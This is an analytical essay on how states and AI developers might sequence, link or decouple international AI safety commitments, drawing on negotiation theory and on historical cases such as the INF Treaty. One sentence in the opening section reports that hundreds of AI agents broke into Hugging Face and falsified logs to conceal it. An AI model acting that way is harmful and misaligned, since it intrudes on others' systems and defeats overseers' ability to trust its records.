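# Sequencing and decoupling international AI safety commitments among states and developers

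## What is being negotiated, by whom, and in what words

An international AI safety commitment is a promise by a state or a company about how it will build, test or use advanced AI. Governments made the first broad one in November 2023, at a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park for 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they called many AI risks "inherently international in nature" and resolved to work on them together. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, while each wrote its own policies, which could differ. They also placed a "particularly strong responsibility" on developers, the companies that train those models. None of the governments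 promised to stop doing anything, and negotiations since then have been about which more substantive promises could follow.

### The commitments on offer

The lightest commitment is to tell the other side when something has gone wrong. Washington proposed such a notification system to Beijing on 20 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Within a week the two presidents had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced. One likely trigger, suggested by Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, is an autonomous agent (a model that carries out online tasks by itself) breaking into websites in the other country. His example is plausible because nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models had already penetrated Hugging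 Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide their tracks. Notification requires a country to give up almost no capability, but it takes preparation. Triolo pointed out that each government must first make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree how serious an incident has to be. The meaning of "incident" is also unsettled. An investor asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether it would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

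The next kind of commitment is to shared testing methods, meaning agreement on how to test a model for dangerous abilities and perhaps on doing so before release. Ten countries, the European Union and ten developers backed this kind of cooperation at Bletchley, in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China had joined the Declaration but is not listed on the testing statement. By November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected to exchange testing practices with Beijing. Sharing testing methods is more demanding for a government than notification, because a test reveals what its designers worry about. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the cyber benchmark in a June 2026 US executive order is secret for this reason, since publishing the thresholds could expose offensive and defensive capabilities.

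A third kind of commitment rules out particular uses of AI without limiting its development. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Campaigners want much more. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which has over 300 prominent signatories according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), asked in 2025 for a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

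The most demanding commitments limit training itself, or the pace of progress. *Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping training. One design caps the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adopts this cap as a working assumption but notes that better data and algorithms would keep raising capabilities under it. Another design limits the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models develop their own successors. A full pause goes further. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

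A limit on training also needs supporting measures. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists hardware consolidation, research restrictions and international verification alongside the training thresholds, and suggests that the two powers could begin by telling each other where their major data centres are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also starts with information exchanges and advance notice of large training runs. Negotiations over a ban on training above a strict threshold come only in its third stage.

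Ranking commitments from easy to hard gives a slightly different order than ranking them from light to heavy. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the developer Anthropic, ranked possible agreements by feasibility, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He put a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, ahead of testing before release. That order seems right, because a government gives up little by promising not to do something it never wanted to do, while joint testing requires it to let a rival learn something about its models. Amodei placed the speed limit third, and his fuller list in DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility* puts a general pause last.

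### The parties and what each can promise

The United States and China train the most capable models, so most proposals start with them. Each has several agencies involved, and the Asia Society analysis describes an "expertise-authority gap" on both sides. In Washington, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows the most about testing frontier models but has no power to stop their release. The security agencies have authority but less of that expertise. The Treasury leads the talks with Beijing because they grew out of trade negotiations. China divides responsibility among ministries, the internet regulator and the security services, and no body has a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks.

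Other states are involved as signatories, hosts of data centres and possible latecomers to the frontier. Both powers court them. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. International bodies could set standards or house an agreement, but the powers disagree about which bodies should do so. At a Pacific summit in 2025, Xi proposed a global body to govern AI, according to Regan's (2025) CNN report, *China's Xi in the limelight at Pacific summit*. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, found that the two governments disagree about what role, if any, the United Nations should have. Developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and China's Moonshot AI are also involved, as they own the models and employ the people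 who understand them.

Each party has a reason to wait for the rest. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that pauses while its rivals continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. The same holds among countries. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize when a catastrophe at any one would ruin them all. In its baseline case, the risk of catastrophe is 75.0 percent when the labs race and 4.1 percent when they follow a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. Both figures depend on assumed parameters, and the gap between them is more informative than either one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives a less bleak result. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to go, from stopped to full speed. At intermediate levels of danger, there are two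 stable outcomes: both firms race, or both hold back. Much then depends on what each firm expects of the other, and a credible commitment can change that expectation.

A state can promise more than a developer can. It can pass a law that binds every developer in its territory, including those that object and those that do not exist yet, so it can promise another state that nobody within its borders will train a model above some threshold. A developer can promise only its own conduct. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and their signatures create no obligations for other companies. But a state's power to bind developers gives the other side no assurance until the state uses it. Under the June 2026 executive order, developers may give the US government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, but they may also decline.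 Washington could not rely on that order alone to promise Beijing that every American lab would submit its models for testing.

### The vocabulary of bargaining

The US and Chinese governments use different names for the same talks. The White House announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry announced an AI Dialogue. The terms below come from the study of bargaining and are more settled.

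A *package* is a set of issues that the parties accept or reject together, such as a single text covering an incident channel, joint testing and chip exports. *Issue linkage* makes agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. For example, China might accept a cap on training only if the United States relaxes its controls on advanced chips. *Decoupling* separates issues or negotiating tracks so that the parties can settle one without the other. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a 2026 column in The Korea Times, argues for decoupling safety talks from the wider economic contest. The usual reason for decoupling is a *hold-out issue*, a single unresolved issue that blocks agreement on everything tied to it. Chip controls would become one if Beijing refused to sign a testing accord until they were eased and Washington refused to ease them.

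*Sequencing* is choosing the order in which issues are settled, parties join and obligations begin. For example, two states might run an incident channel for a year before they discuss testing methods. A *track* is a separate line of negotiation with its own parties and agenda. Tracks can be unofficial. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, for instance, have convened experts on AI and national security since 2019. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) credit these "Track II" meetings with helping to prepare the first government talks in Geneva.

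A *hold-out party* is a state or developer that stays outside an agreement to free-ride or win better terms, such as a country that refuses a training cap and invites the affected companies to move there. A *side payment* is money, technology or access given to a party to accept a deal it would otherwise refuse. For example, the same country might join in return for licences to buy advanced chips. A party's *fallback* is what it gets if there is no agreement. For the United States, the fallback to a training cap is to keep racing with whatever lead it has.

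A party accepts only deals that are better than its fallback. The *zone of agreement* is the set of deals that every party would accept. If a deal *x* is worth *u*ᵢ(*x*) to party *i*, and that party's fallback is worth *d*ᵢ, then *x* lies in the zone when *u*ᵢ(*x*) > *d*ᵢ for every *i*. In an invented example, a leading state and a following state negotiate, and each measures value as a gain or loss relative to its fallback.

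| Deal | Leader | Follower | In the zone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident channel | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Training cap | −2 | +3 | No |
| Channel and cap as a package | −1 | +4 | No |
| Cap, with a side payment of 2.5 to the leader | +0.5 | +0.5 | Yes |

The cap fails because the leading state would rather keep racing. Tying the channel to the cap makes the channel fail too, although both states wanted it. A side payment from the trailing state makes the cap acceptable to the leader, since the trailing state gains more from the cap than the leader loses.

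Real negotiators have to guess at these values, and their guesses differ. Trump put the American lead at a year or more in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* and said the country would not be "putting on brakes". Finke uses a lead of about seven months. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both governments expect to do well in a race, both will rate their fallback highly, and there may be no cap on training that suits them both. The same confidence can make lighter commitments easier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's belief in the American lead gives him room to approve talks on AI.

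The zone also moves with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause that everyone respects, so a state that secretly cheated would need less time to reach the frozen frontier the later it started, even if the gap in capabilities stayed the same. Even if both sides prefer a pause to racing when they sign it, that preference may change.

### Main dates, 2023 to 2026

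Camp and Bachman trace the US-China steps until early 2025. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* covers company heads' statements in the summer and autumn of 2026, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* covers the series of summits in the same period.

- **1 November 2023:** Countries at the Bletchley Park summit agree the Bletchley Declaration.
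- **2 November 2023:** Ten countries, the European Union and ten developers back cooperation on safety testing.
- **November 2023:** The United States and China recognise the need for formal talks on AI.
- **May 2024:** US and Chinese officials hold their first official AI dialogue, in Geneva.
- **May 2024:** Developers make voluntary safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul.
- **November 2024:** Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons, in Lima.
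- **February 2025:** US Vice President JD Vance warns against excessive regulation at the Paris AI summit.
- **September 2025:** The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks for a binding agreement by the end of 2026.
- **31 October–1 November 2025:** Xi proposes a global AI body at the Pacific summit in Gyeongju, South Korea.
- **May 2026:** Trump and Xi discuss an AI dialogue in Beijing, and China announces it.
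- **June 2026:** A US executive order sets up voluntary, classified testing of frontier models.
- **July 2026:** Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a standards body for frontier AI.
- **17 July 2026:** China forms AI partnerships with 28 nations in Shanghai.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei calls for pacing, and the heads of rival developers soon voice support.
- **26 September 2026:** The United States and China announce an incident channel and an AI dialogue.
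- **29 September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agree on human involvement in major military decisions.
- **Mid-December 2026 (planned):** Trump and Xi meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The choices, in order

Negotiators face the following choices in roughly this order, though a refusal at any point can send the talks back to an earlier choice.

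1. Which issues should the parties bargain over together, and should chips and trade be among them?
2. If one issue blocks the rest, can the parties split it off without losing someone's reason to sign?
3. Should talks begin with two states, a small group or everyone?
4. Which reluctant states are worth paying to join, and in what currency?
5. Which obligation starts first, and what has to happen before the next one begins?
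6. What can developers promise in the meantime, in what order, and how can states build on those promises?
7. What will hold the agreement together when relations sour or a new government takes office?

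## Deciding which issues to bargain over together

The issues negotiators include in a deal can determine whether they reach one. In the invented example above, two states lose an incident channel they both wanted because it is tied to a training cap. But linking issues can also turn two proposals that would each fail alone into a package that both sides sign.

### How linkage creates agreement

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that in most of the well-known linkage proposals of their day, a country tried to use its strength on one issue to apply pressure on another. They pointed out that linking issues can also benefit both sides, an idea they took from the economics of exchange. People trade when each wants what the other has more than what they give up for it, and governments can trade concessions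 for the same reason.

*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) analyzes how adding or removing issues changes a negotiation. Adding an issue can create or enlarge a zone of agreement, but it can also destroy the zone or let the stronger side take more of the gains.

Suppose state A wants joint safety testing and state B wants licences to buy A's chips. Testing is worth +6 to A but −2 to B, which would have to reveal something about its models. The licences are worth +5 to B but −3 to A, which would be supplying a rival. As before, each number is a gain or loss relative to no agreement.

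| Deal | A | B | Do both sign? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety testing | +6 | −2 | No |
| Chip licences | −3 | +5 | No |
| Testing and chips | +3 | +3 | Yes |
| Testing, chips and a distillation ban | +4 | −1 | No |
| Testing and chips, if the chips cost A 7 | −1 | +3 | No |

B would reject testing on its own because it would lose from it, and A would reject the licences on their own for the same reason. Both can accept the two together because each gains more on the issue it wants than it loses on the issue it concedes.

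Suppose A also asks for a ban on distillation, which means training a model on answers harvested from a rival's model. The ban is worth +1 to A and −4 to B. B's total drops to −1, so it rejects the whole package, and A loses the 3 it would have gained from the original pair. A has a reason to try, because if the ban were worth only −2 to B, B would still come out ahead by 1 and might sign. A would then gain 1 more at B's expense, but the two states' joint gain would fall from 6 to 5.

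The last row of the table changes only A's estimate of its loss on chips. A gains 6 from testing, so the paired deal fails if A expects to lose more than 6 on chips. In this row, A loses 1 overall and B gains 3, so the joint gain is still positive and B could in principle compensate A.

A could also offer fewer chips. If A licenses a share *s* of them, and both A's loss and B's benefit from the licences shrink in proportion, then A accepts when 6 − 7*s* > 0 and B accepts when 5*s* − 2 > 0. Any share between 40 percent and about 86 percent satisfies both. At 60 percent, A gains 1.8 and B gains 1. If A would lose *c* by licensing all the chips, a workable share must be between 2/5 and 6/*c*, so some trade is possible as long as *c* is below 15. A's loss may not shrink in proportion, since a moderate number of chips might be enough for B to train a frontier model. Still, a negotiator who thinks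 A would lose too much by licensing all the chips should check whether licensing fewer would work before giving up on the trade.

Linking issues has drawbacks that the table leaves out. Sebenius warned that unforeseen connections between issues and the need for more information can upset the calculation. In *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (2004), a study of linkage in environmental talks, Carraro and Marchiori note that both early works also stressed the extra transaction costs. For AI, linking an agreement on testing to one on chips would mean that model evaluators and export-control officials all have to finish their work before anyone can sign.

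### What happened when negotiators linked issues

Farm trade is a hard case for linkage because farmers in Japan and Europe could punish any government that opened their markets. *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001) studied 267 cases between 1970 and 1999 in which the United States asked Japan (153) or the European Union (114) to lower a barrier to farm imports. Each case is one commodity, or group of commodities, in one negotiation.

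She scored each case from 0 to 3 by how strongly it linked farming to other sectors. Talks about farm goods alone scored 0. Loose talks across several sectors, such as those in the Pacific trade forum APEC, scored 1. The Tokyo Round of world trade talks (1973–1979) scored 2, because its agenda combined industry and farming but countries could pick among ten separate agreements at the end. The Uruguay Round (1986–1994) scored 3, because countries had to accept everything or nothing. A few legal complaints that combined farm and industrial goods also scored 3.

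Davis then estimated how the score changed the chances of no, minor or major liberalisation, holding constant other influences such as economic growth and threats of sanctions. Going from no linkage to the strongest linkage raised the probability of major liberalisation by 70 percentage points in Japan and 41 in the European Union. Going from no threat to the strongest threat raised it by 38 points in Japan, but threats had no statistically significant effect in the European Union.

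She attributes this to domestic politics, since a manufacturer has little reason to care about rice until its access to foreign markets depends on a deal over rice. In December 1991 Arthur Dunkel, head of the world trade body, put every part of the Uruguay Round into one draft text. Japan's export association endorsed all of it at once and urged its government to be more flexible on farming. Two years later, Japan ended its ban on rice imports. In the looser APEC talks of 1998, businesses stayed mostly quiet and Japan refused even a small concession on fish.

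The governments in the Uruguay Round also had to convince each other that the choice really was "everything or nothing". Latin American delegations did the most to make this convincing when they walked out of a 1990 meeting in Brussels and refused to negotiate on anything until the United States, Europe and Japan agreed to a serious farm package. In the Tokyo Round, the United States had said that it could not ratify a deal without farm reform, but it had refused to negotiate over its own farm protection, which made its resolve look weak.

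The published version, *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004), adds case studies and reaches the same conclusion. But her score describes the forum where countries negotiated, and many of the top scores come from the Uruguay Round alone. Anything else unusual about that round will have inflated or reduced the apparent effect of linkage, so the direction of the result seems more reliable than its size.

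Military alliances are closer to AI safety in that the governments negotiating them are worried about survival. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) examined whether offers of trade cooperation made agreement more likely in European alliance negotiations from 1860 to 1945. Because a list of signed treaties omits offers that failed, he combined a database of alliance treaties with his own record of talks that had collapsed. He then compared negotiations that included a trade offer with similar ones that did not. Trade offers substantially increased the chance of agreement, by 36 percentage points in his dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*. He also found there that states caught between two rivals suffered fewer invasions, and fewer betrayals by their allies, when their alliance treaties included trade provisions.

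The numbers rest on few cases, since only 20 of the 308 negotiations that Poast recorded between 1815 and 1945 included any economic offer. His sources may also have missed some offers in talks that failed, and when he allowed for this, the largest possible effect fell to 23 points. Before 1860, trade offers appear to have made agreement less likely, although that sample is even smaller. Free-trade deals were not yet a normal part of European diplomacy, so the governments offered one may not have wanted it, and adding an issue can only help if the other side values it.

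### Chips for safety

The most discussed linkage in US-China talks is "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips and China would accept stronger safety commitments. When the two governments held their first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift the export controls, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026).

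McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China under Biden, describes the meeting in the same way in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls the exchange constructive, but it also records that the sides raised their "respective concerns". The United States wanted to discuss testing, while China wanted to discuss chips. Washington would not trade concessions on one for concessions on the other, and the second round never took place after Trump returned to office in 2025.

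Washington has since licensed some chips to China, but in return for money. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved limited exports of the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips. The terms gave the US government a share of the sales revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing. By May, Fudan University reports, about ten Chinese companies had approval to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. The Fudan analysts explain that sending the chips through the United States raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access. Accepting the terms could also look like accepting Washington's authority over the supply chain. In November, Bessent still described a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times, although the H200 remained the best chip China could license.

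Chinese demand for H200s on Washington's terms is weak, but demand for the best American chips appears to be strong. Chinese companies have been renting American computing power in other countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that this remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

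On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the renting. Its new rule requires suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China or other restricted countries more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the power of about 750 H200 chips. That is one percent of what a single approved Chinese company could buy outright.

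Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Operators also need permission if they later start renting chips they have already installed to a restricted company above the threshold (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, although recipients with American headquarters are exempt (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

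Officials will judge applications to supply these data centres case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Washington could therefore negotiate by granting or refusing access in measured amounts, much like the share *s* above. But its control over that access is not entirely secure. The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale interprets as a sign of a split within the government in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The firm adds that the department used to tell companies that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and that the department had backed a bill to change the law.

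Beijing threatened countermeasures on 17 November. Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and China's account of the meeting included a call for closer coordination on AI safety but did not mention chips, as The Straits Times reported. China's diplomats did not publicly make safety talks depend on chips this time, whatever they wanted in Geneva.

### What the chips would cost the United States

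Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the United States should consider the trade. In an interview that Domino Theory reported in May 2026, he said that export controls had not stopped China from building powerful AI, so the United States should not treat them as non-negotiable. In the terms of the example, he thinks A would lose little by conceding on chips. He also calls the controls an act of aggression, which suggests that lifting them would be worth a lot to B. The Fudan analysts likewise treat chips as the most practical test of sincerity in the AI dialogue, and an easy one to verify.

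Singer rejects the trade for 2026 as firmly as Washington rejected it in 2024. He also thinks a grand bargain to end the AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. He proposes a narrow conversation about testing models for extreme risks, which he thinks is possible now because China takes those risks more seriously. He cites the Shanghai AI Lab, which has built its own tests for them and obtained results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark considered similar to his company's. If Singer is right, B's −2 for testing is out of date. Once testing is worth even a little to China in its own right, A does not need to offer chips in exchange.

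McGuire objects instead that selling the chips would give away the source of American leverage. He puts China about eight months behind and thinks it will not accept real limits while it believes it can catch up. He estimates that closing the gaps in export controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. China would then fear American AI enough to want an agreement that limited it even modestly. China would also be more likely to comply, for fear that superior American models could detect cheating. He therefore wants export controls kept out of the dialogue, and wants Washington to tighten them while the talks continue.

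Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar case and adds that companies in a close race will feel pressure to release models before taking proper precautions. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit commercially from the policy, but that does not make its point about haste wrong. Bessent has also said he doubts the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States is now.

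This argument assumes that a wide lead would make China more eager for limits without making the United States less so, but it may do both. A country two years ahead is better off without a deal than one eight months ahead, so it has less reason to accept limits on its own models. McGuire's plan works only if Washington is still willing to offer such limits once it has the lead. The consultant Paul Triolo also argues that portraying Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes will make technical talks on safety harder. Davis's study of farm negotiations offers a little evidence on this kind of pressure. In Japan, American threats were less effective than linkage, but she found no sign that they backfired.

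Mallaby and the other camp disagree mostly about how much A loses by licensing the chips. Both accept that Chinese models are close to the frontier, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. The Fudan analysts cite a gap of only 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026 on Arena, a widely used ranking. They also report that Chinese chips made up more than 41 percent of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025. Mallaby concludes from the small gap that the controls achieve little and that A would lose little by giving them up.

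Anthropic says Chinese developers have kept up by getting around the controls. They use smuggled chips, rent others abroad and distil American models. Anthropic also cites an analysis that puts the computing power produced by Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. That is compatible with the 41 percent figure, since a large share of an undersupplied market can still be a small amount of computing power. If the Chinese labs are this short of chips, a generous sale could remove their main constraint, and A might well lose 7 or more from it.

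The estimate for rented computing supports Anthropic's reading. If a quarter of China's AI capacity could soon come from data centres abroad, the success of Chinese models so far is weak evidence of how they would do without American chips. The November rule may provide better evidence. If it cuts off most of the renting and Chinese models fall well behind during 2027, access to the chips was a large concession. If Chinese developers keep pace anyway, Mallaby's view that it was a small one will look about right.

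The value of China's side of the bargain is also in dispute. McGuire thinks that any agreement on AI safety would be impossible to verify at present and that China would probably not honour it. If so, A's +6 for testing would fall, perhaps below even a modest loss from supplying the chips. China could also stop cooperating with a testing programme at any time, and chips already delivered would be hard to take back.

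### When to link

Linking two issues makes sense when each party cares most about the issue on which the other can more easily concede, as was the case in Geneva. When both sides rank the issues the same way, putting them in one package only gives the parties more to argue about.

The stakes also need to be comparable. If A gains 1 from an incident channel but loses 3 by conceding on chips, it has no reason to trade one for the other, however much B wants the chips. Beijing is likewise unlikely to accept a cap on training in return for H200s that its companies are hardly ordering. A serious offer would probably have to include better chips or access to rented computing, which Washington least wants to give.

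Finally, each side has to believe that the other will withhold its concession if there is no trade. This is easier to believe when the concession hurts the side making it. In the example, A loses 3 by licensing chips, so B has good reason to expect A to refuse unless it gets something in return. But the H200 approvals showed that Washington would approve the sale of some chips for a share of the revenue, without any promise about safety. The November rule makes refusal more believable for rented computing, as long as it remains in force. China's threat to withhold cooperation on testing over chips is less believable the more China wants testing for its own protection.

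Each side must also believe that the other can deliver what it promises, which may depend on people outside the negotiations. Teasdale (2012) describes a European Union deal of June 2008 in which Britain stopped blocking one labour law and accepted another in return for concessions on both. The European Parliament, which was not a party to the deal, rejected the concessions, so the linkage failed. A US president who offered chips in return for safety commitments would face a similar risk from Congress, where a House committee has already advanced a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

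On this test, the United States should not offer chips for an incident channel or an exchange of testing methods, because China seems willing to discuss both without them. Chips make more sense in return for a commitment that China would otherwise refuse, such as a limit on training. Even then, the United States would need some confidence that it could check the limit before it supplied chips that could help China break it.

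## Splitting off an issue that blocks agreement

Suppose Washington and Beijing negotiate joint testing, an incident channel and chip exports as one package, and agree on everything except chip exports. They could drop that issue and sign the rest. Whether they should depends on why they can't agree on it.

### Why an issue gets stuck

An issue may block agreement because it is a real red line, on which a party would refuse to concede whatever the other side could offer. The best evidence of a red line is that the party has already given up something it badly wanted rather than concede. More bargaining over the issue is then useless, and the negotiators should split it off and check that what remains is still worth signing.

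A party may be holding the blocking issue as a bargaining chip. It would sign the rest of the deal anyway, because the rest already beats its fallback, but it hopes to win a further concession first. Its negotiators will naturally describe the issue as a red line. The other side can test this claim by offering the rest of the deal alone and refusing further concessions, or by looking at what the party has accepted elsewhere. Washington defends its chip controls on grounds of national security, for example, but the H200 approvals showed that it will relax at least some of them in exchange for something it wants.

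Agreement may also be blocked because the parties cannot check each other's compliance with a limit that both would otherwise accept. One way to find out is to ask each side whether it would sign if a perfect detector existed. If both would, they should defer the issue, set a date for returning to it and work on the detector in the meantime. If no instrument can detect violations, the parties need research. If the instruments would work but a government refuses to let inspectors in, the obstacle is political, and a new leader or a single meeting can remove it.

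The same issue can be a red line for one side and a bargaining chip for the other. Missile defence was both in 1986.

### How the INF Treaty came out of the Reykjavik package

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October 1986 to discuss long-range nuclear weapons, medium-range missiles and missile defence. They nearly agreed that each country would keep 100 warheads on medium-range missiles worldwide and none in Europe. But Gorbachev would sign only a single package, which confined research on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned shield against missiles, to the laboratory. Reagan refused, giving up deep cuts in Soviet missiles to protect the programme, and the whole package failed. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, he complained that Moscow had built the package around killing SDI.

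The Soviet Union kept the package together for four more months. In early February 1987 Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the Soviet general staff, defended it to a visiting group from the Council on Foreign Relations that included Henry Kissinger. The Americans told him that the two countries would make no progress unless they dealt with the issues separately, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019). On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, wrote a long memorandum in favour of "untying the package".

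Yakovlev argued mainly from the American political calendar and did not claim that SDI had become less dangerous. The Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, who had less than two years left in office, and only a major new initiative would get his administration to negotiate seriously. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing and needed good news to accompany it. The Politburo agreed the next day. According to a record held by the National Security Archive, Yegor Ligachev, a senior member who later criticised the treaty, said that cutting the medium-range missiles would not weaken Soviet defences and would win over public opinion. The Soviet leaders thus thought this part of the package was worth signing by itself, and they had gained nothing by holding it back to get concessions on SDI.

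On 28 February 1987, the Soviet negotiator Yuli Vorontsov handed his American counterpart a proposal for a separate treaty on medium-range missiles in Europe (State Department, *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*). American officials had said more than once that these missiles would pose no problem outside the package, and Moscow now invited them to "prove it by deeds". The Soviets thus gave up their own bluff and tested whether the Americans had been bluffing too. Reagan welcomed the move on 3 March and said it removed a serious obstacle (Reagan Library, 1987).

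Moscow still made cuts in long-range missiles depend on keeping weapons out of space, because it considered those two issues inseparable. This had some logic, since the number of long-range missiles a country needs depends heavily on whether its enemy has a shield against them. SDI mattered much less for missiles aimed at targets in Europe.

Then another issue threatened to block the treaty. The Soviets wanted to leave shorter-range missiles to separate talks. Reagan refused in a statement of 27 March (Reagan Library, 1987), because the treaty needed limits on these missiles to be effective. A missile with a range just below the treaty's limit could threaten many of the same targets as the banned missiles.

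This time Gorbachev gave way, telling US Secretary of State George Shultz in April that the treaty could cover shorter-range missiles. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 239 modern SS-23s, which it said could fly only 400 kilometres, and its generals resented the loss. Gorbachev also offered more thorough inspections than Washington was ready for. The Americans had proposed inspections at "any time and place" in March and were surprised when the Soviets accepted. Verification had looked like an insurmountable problem because the Soviets had not permitted it.

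The last obstacle to the Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was a set of West German Pershing missiles with American warheads. The United States would not negotiate over an ally's weapons, so Chancellor Helmut Kohl announced in August 1987 that West Germany would scrap the missiles once the superpowers had scrapped theirs. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under it, and the United States destroyed 846.

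### How the 1963 test ban left out underground tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had faced a harder verification problem a generation earlier. In October 1958 they began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Distant instruments could detect an explosion in the atmosphere, but seismographs could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union regarded inspectors as spies.

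The negotiators ended up bargaining over how many inspections to allow each year. The United States at first wanted about 20 and had come down to seven by early 1963. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three in December 1962 and would not go higher. The remaining gap of four was hard to close because the Americans needed enough visits to make cheating risky, while the Soviets wanted so few that foreigners would see almost nothing.

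In August 1962 the United States and Britain had already offered a second draft treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground and so needed no inspectors. The Soviet Union rejected it. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev accepted the idea, but he tied it to a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, refused to negotiate the pact in Moscow, and Khrushchev settled for a promise that the Western powers would consult their allies about it. The pact had been a bargaining chip, but underground testing was a real verification problem, which the negotiators left for later.

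The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans. Aditya Sinha, a public policy writer, observes in The New Indian Express that it prohibited only the tests that other countries could see.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty also set no deadline for banning underground tests, although the parties said in the preamble that they were seeking an end to all nuclear tests. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the country kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests. Roughly two thirds of all American and Soviet nuclear tests took place after the treaty, all of them underground. A comprehensive ban did not open for signature until 1996, and it is still not in force.

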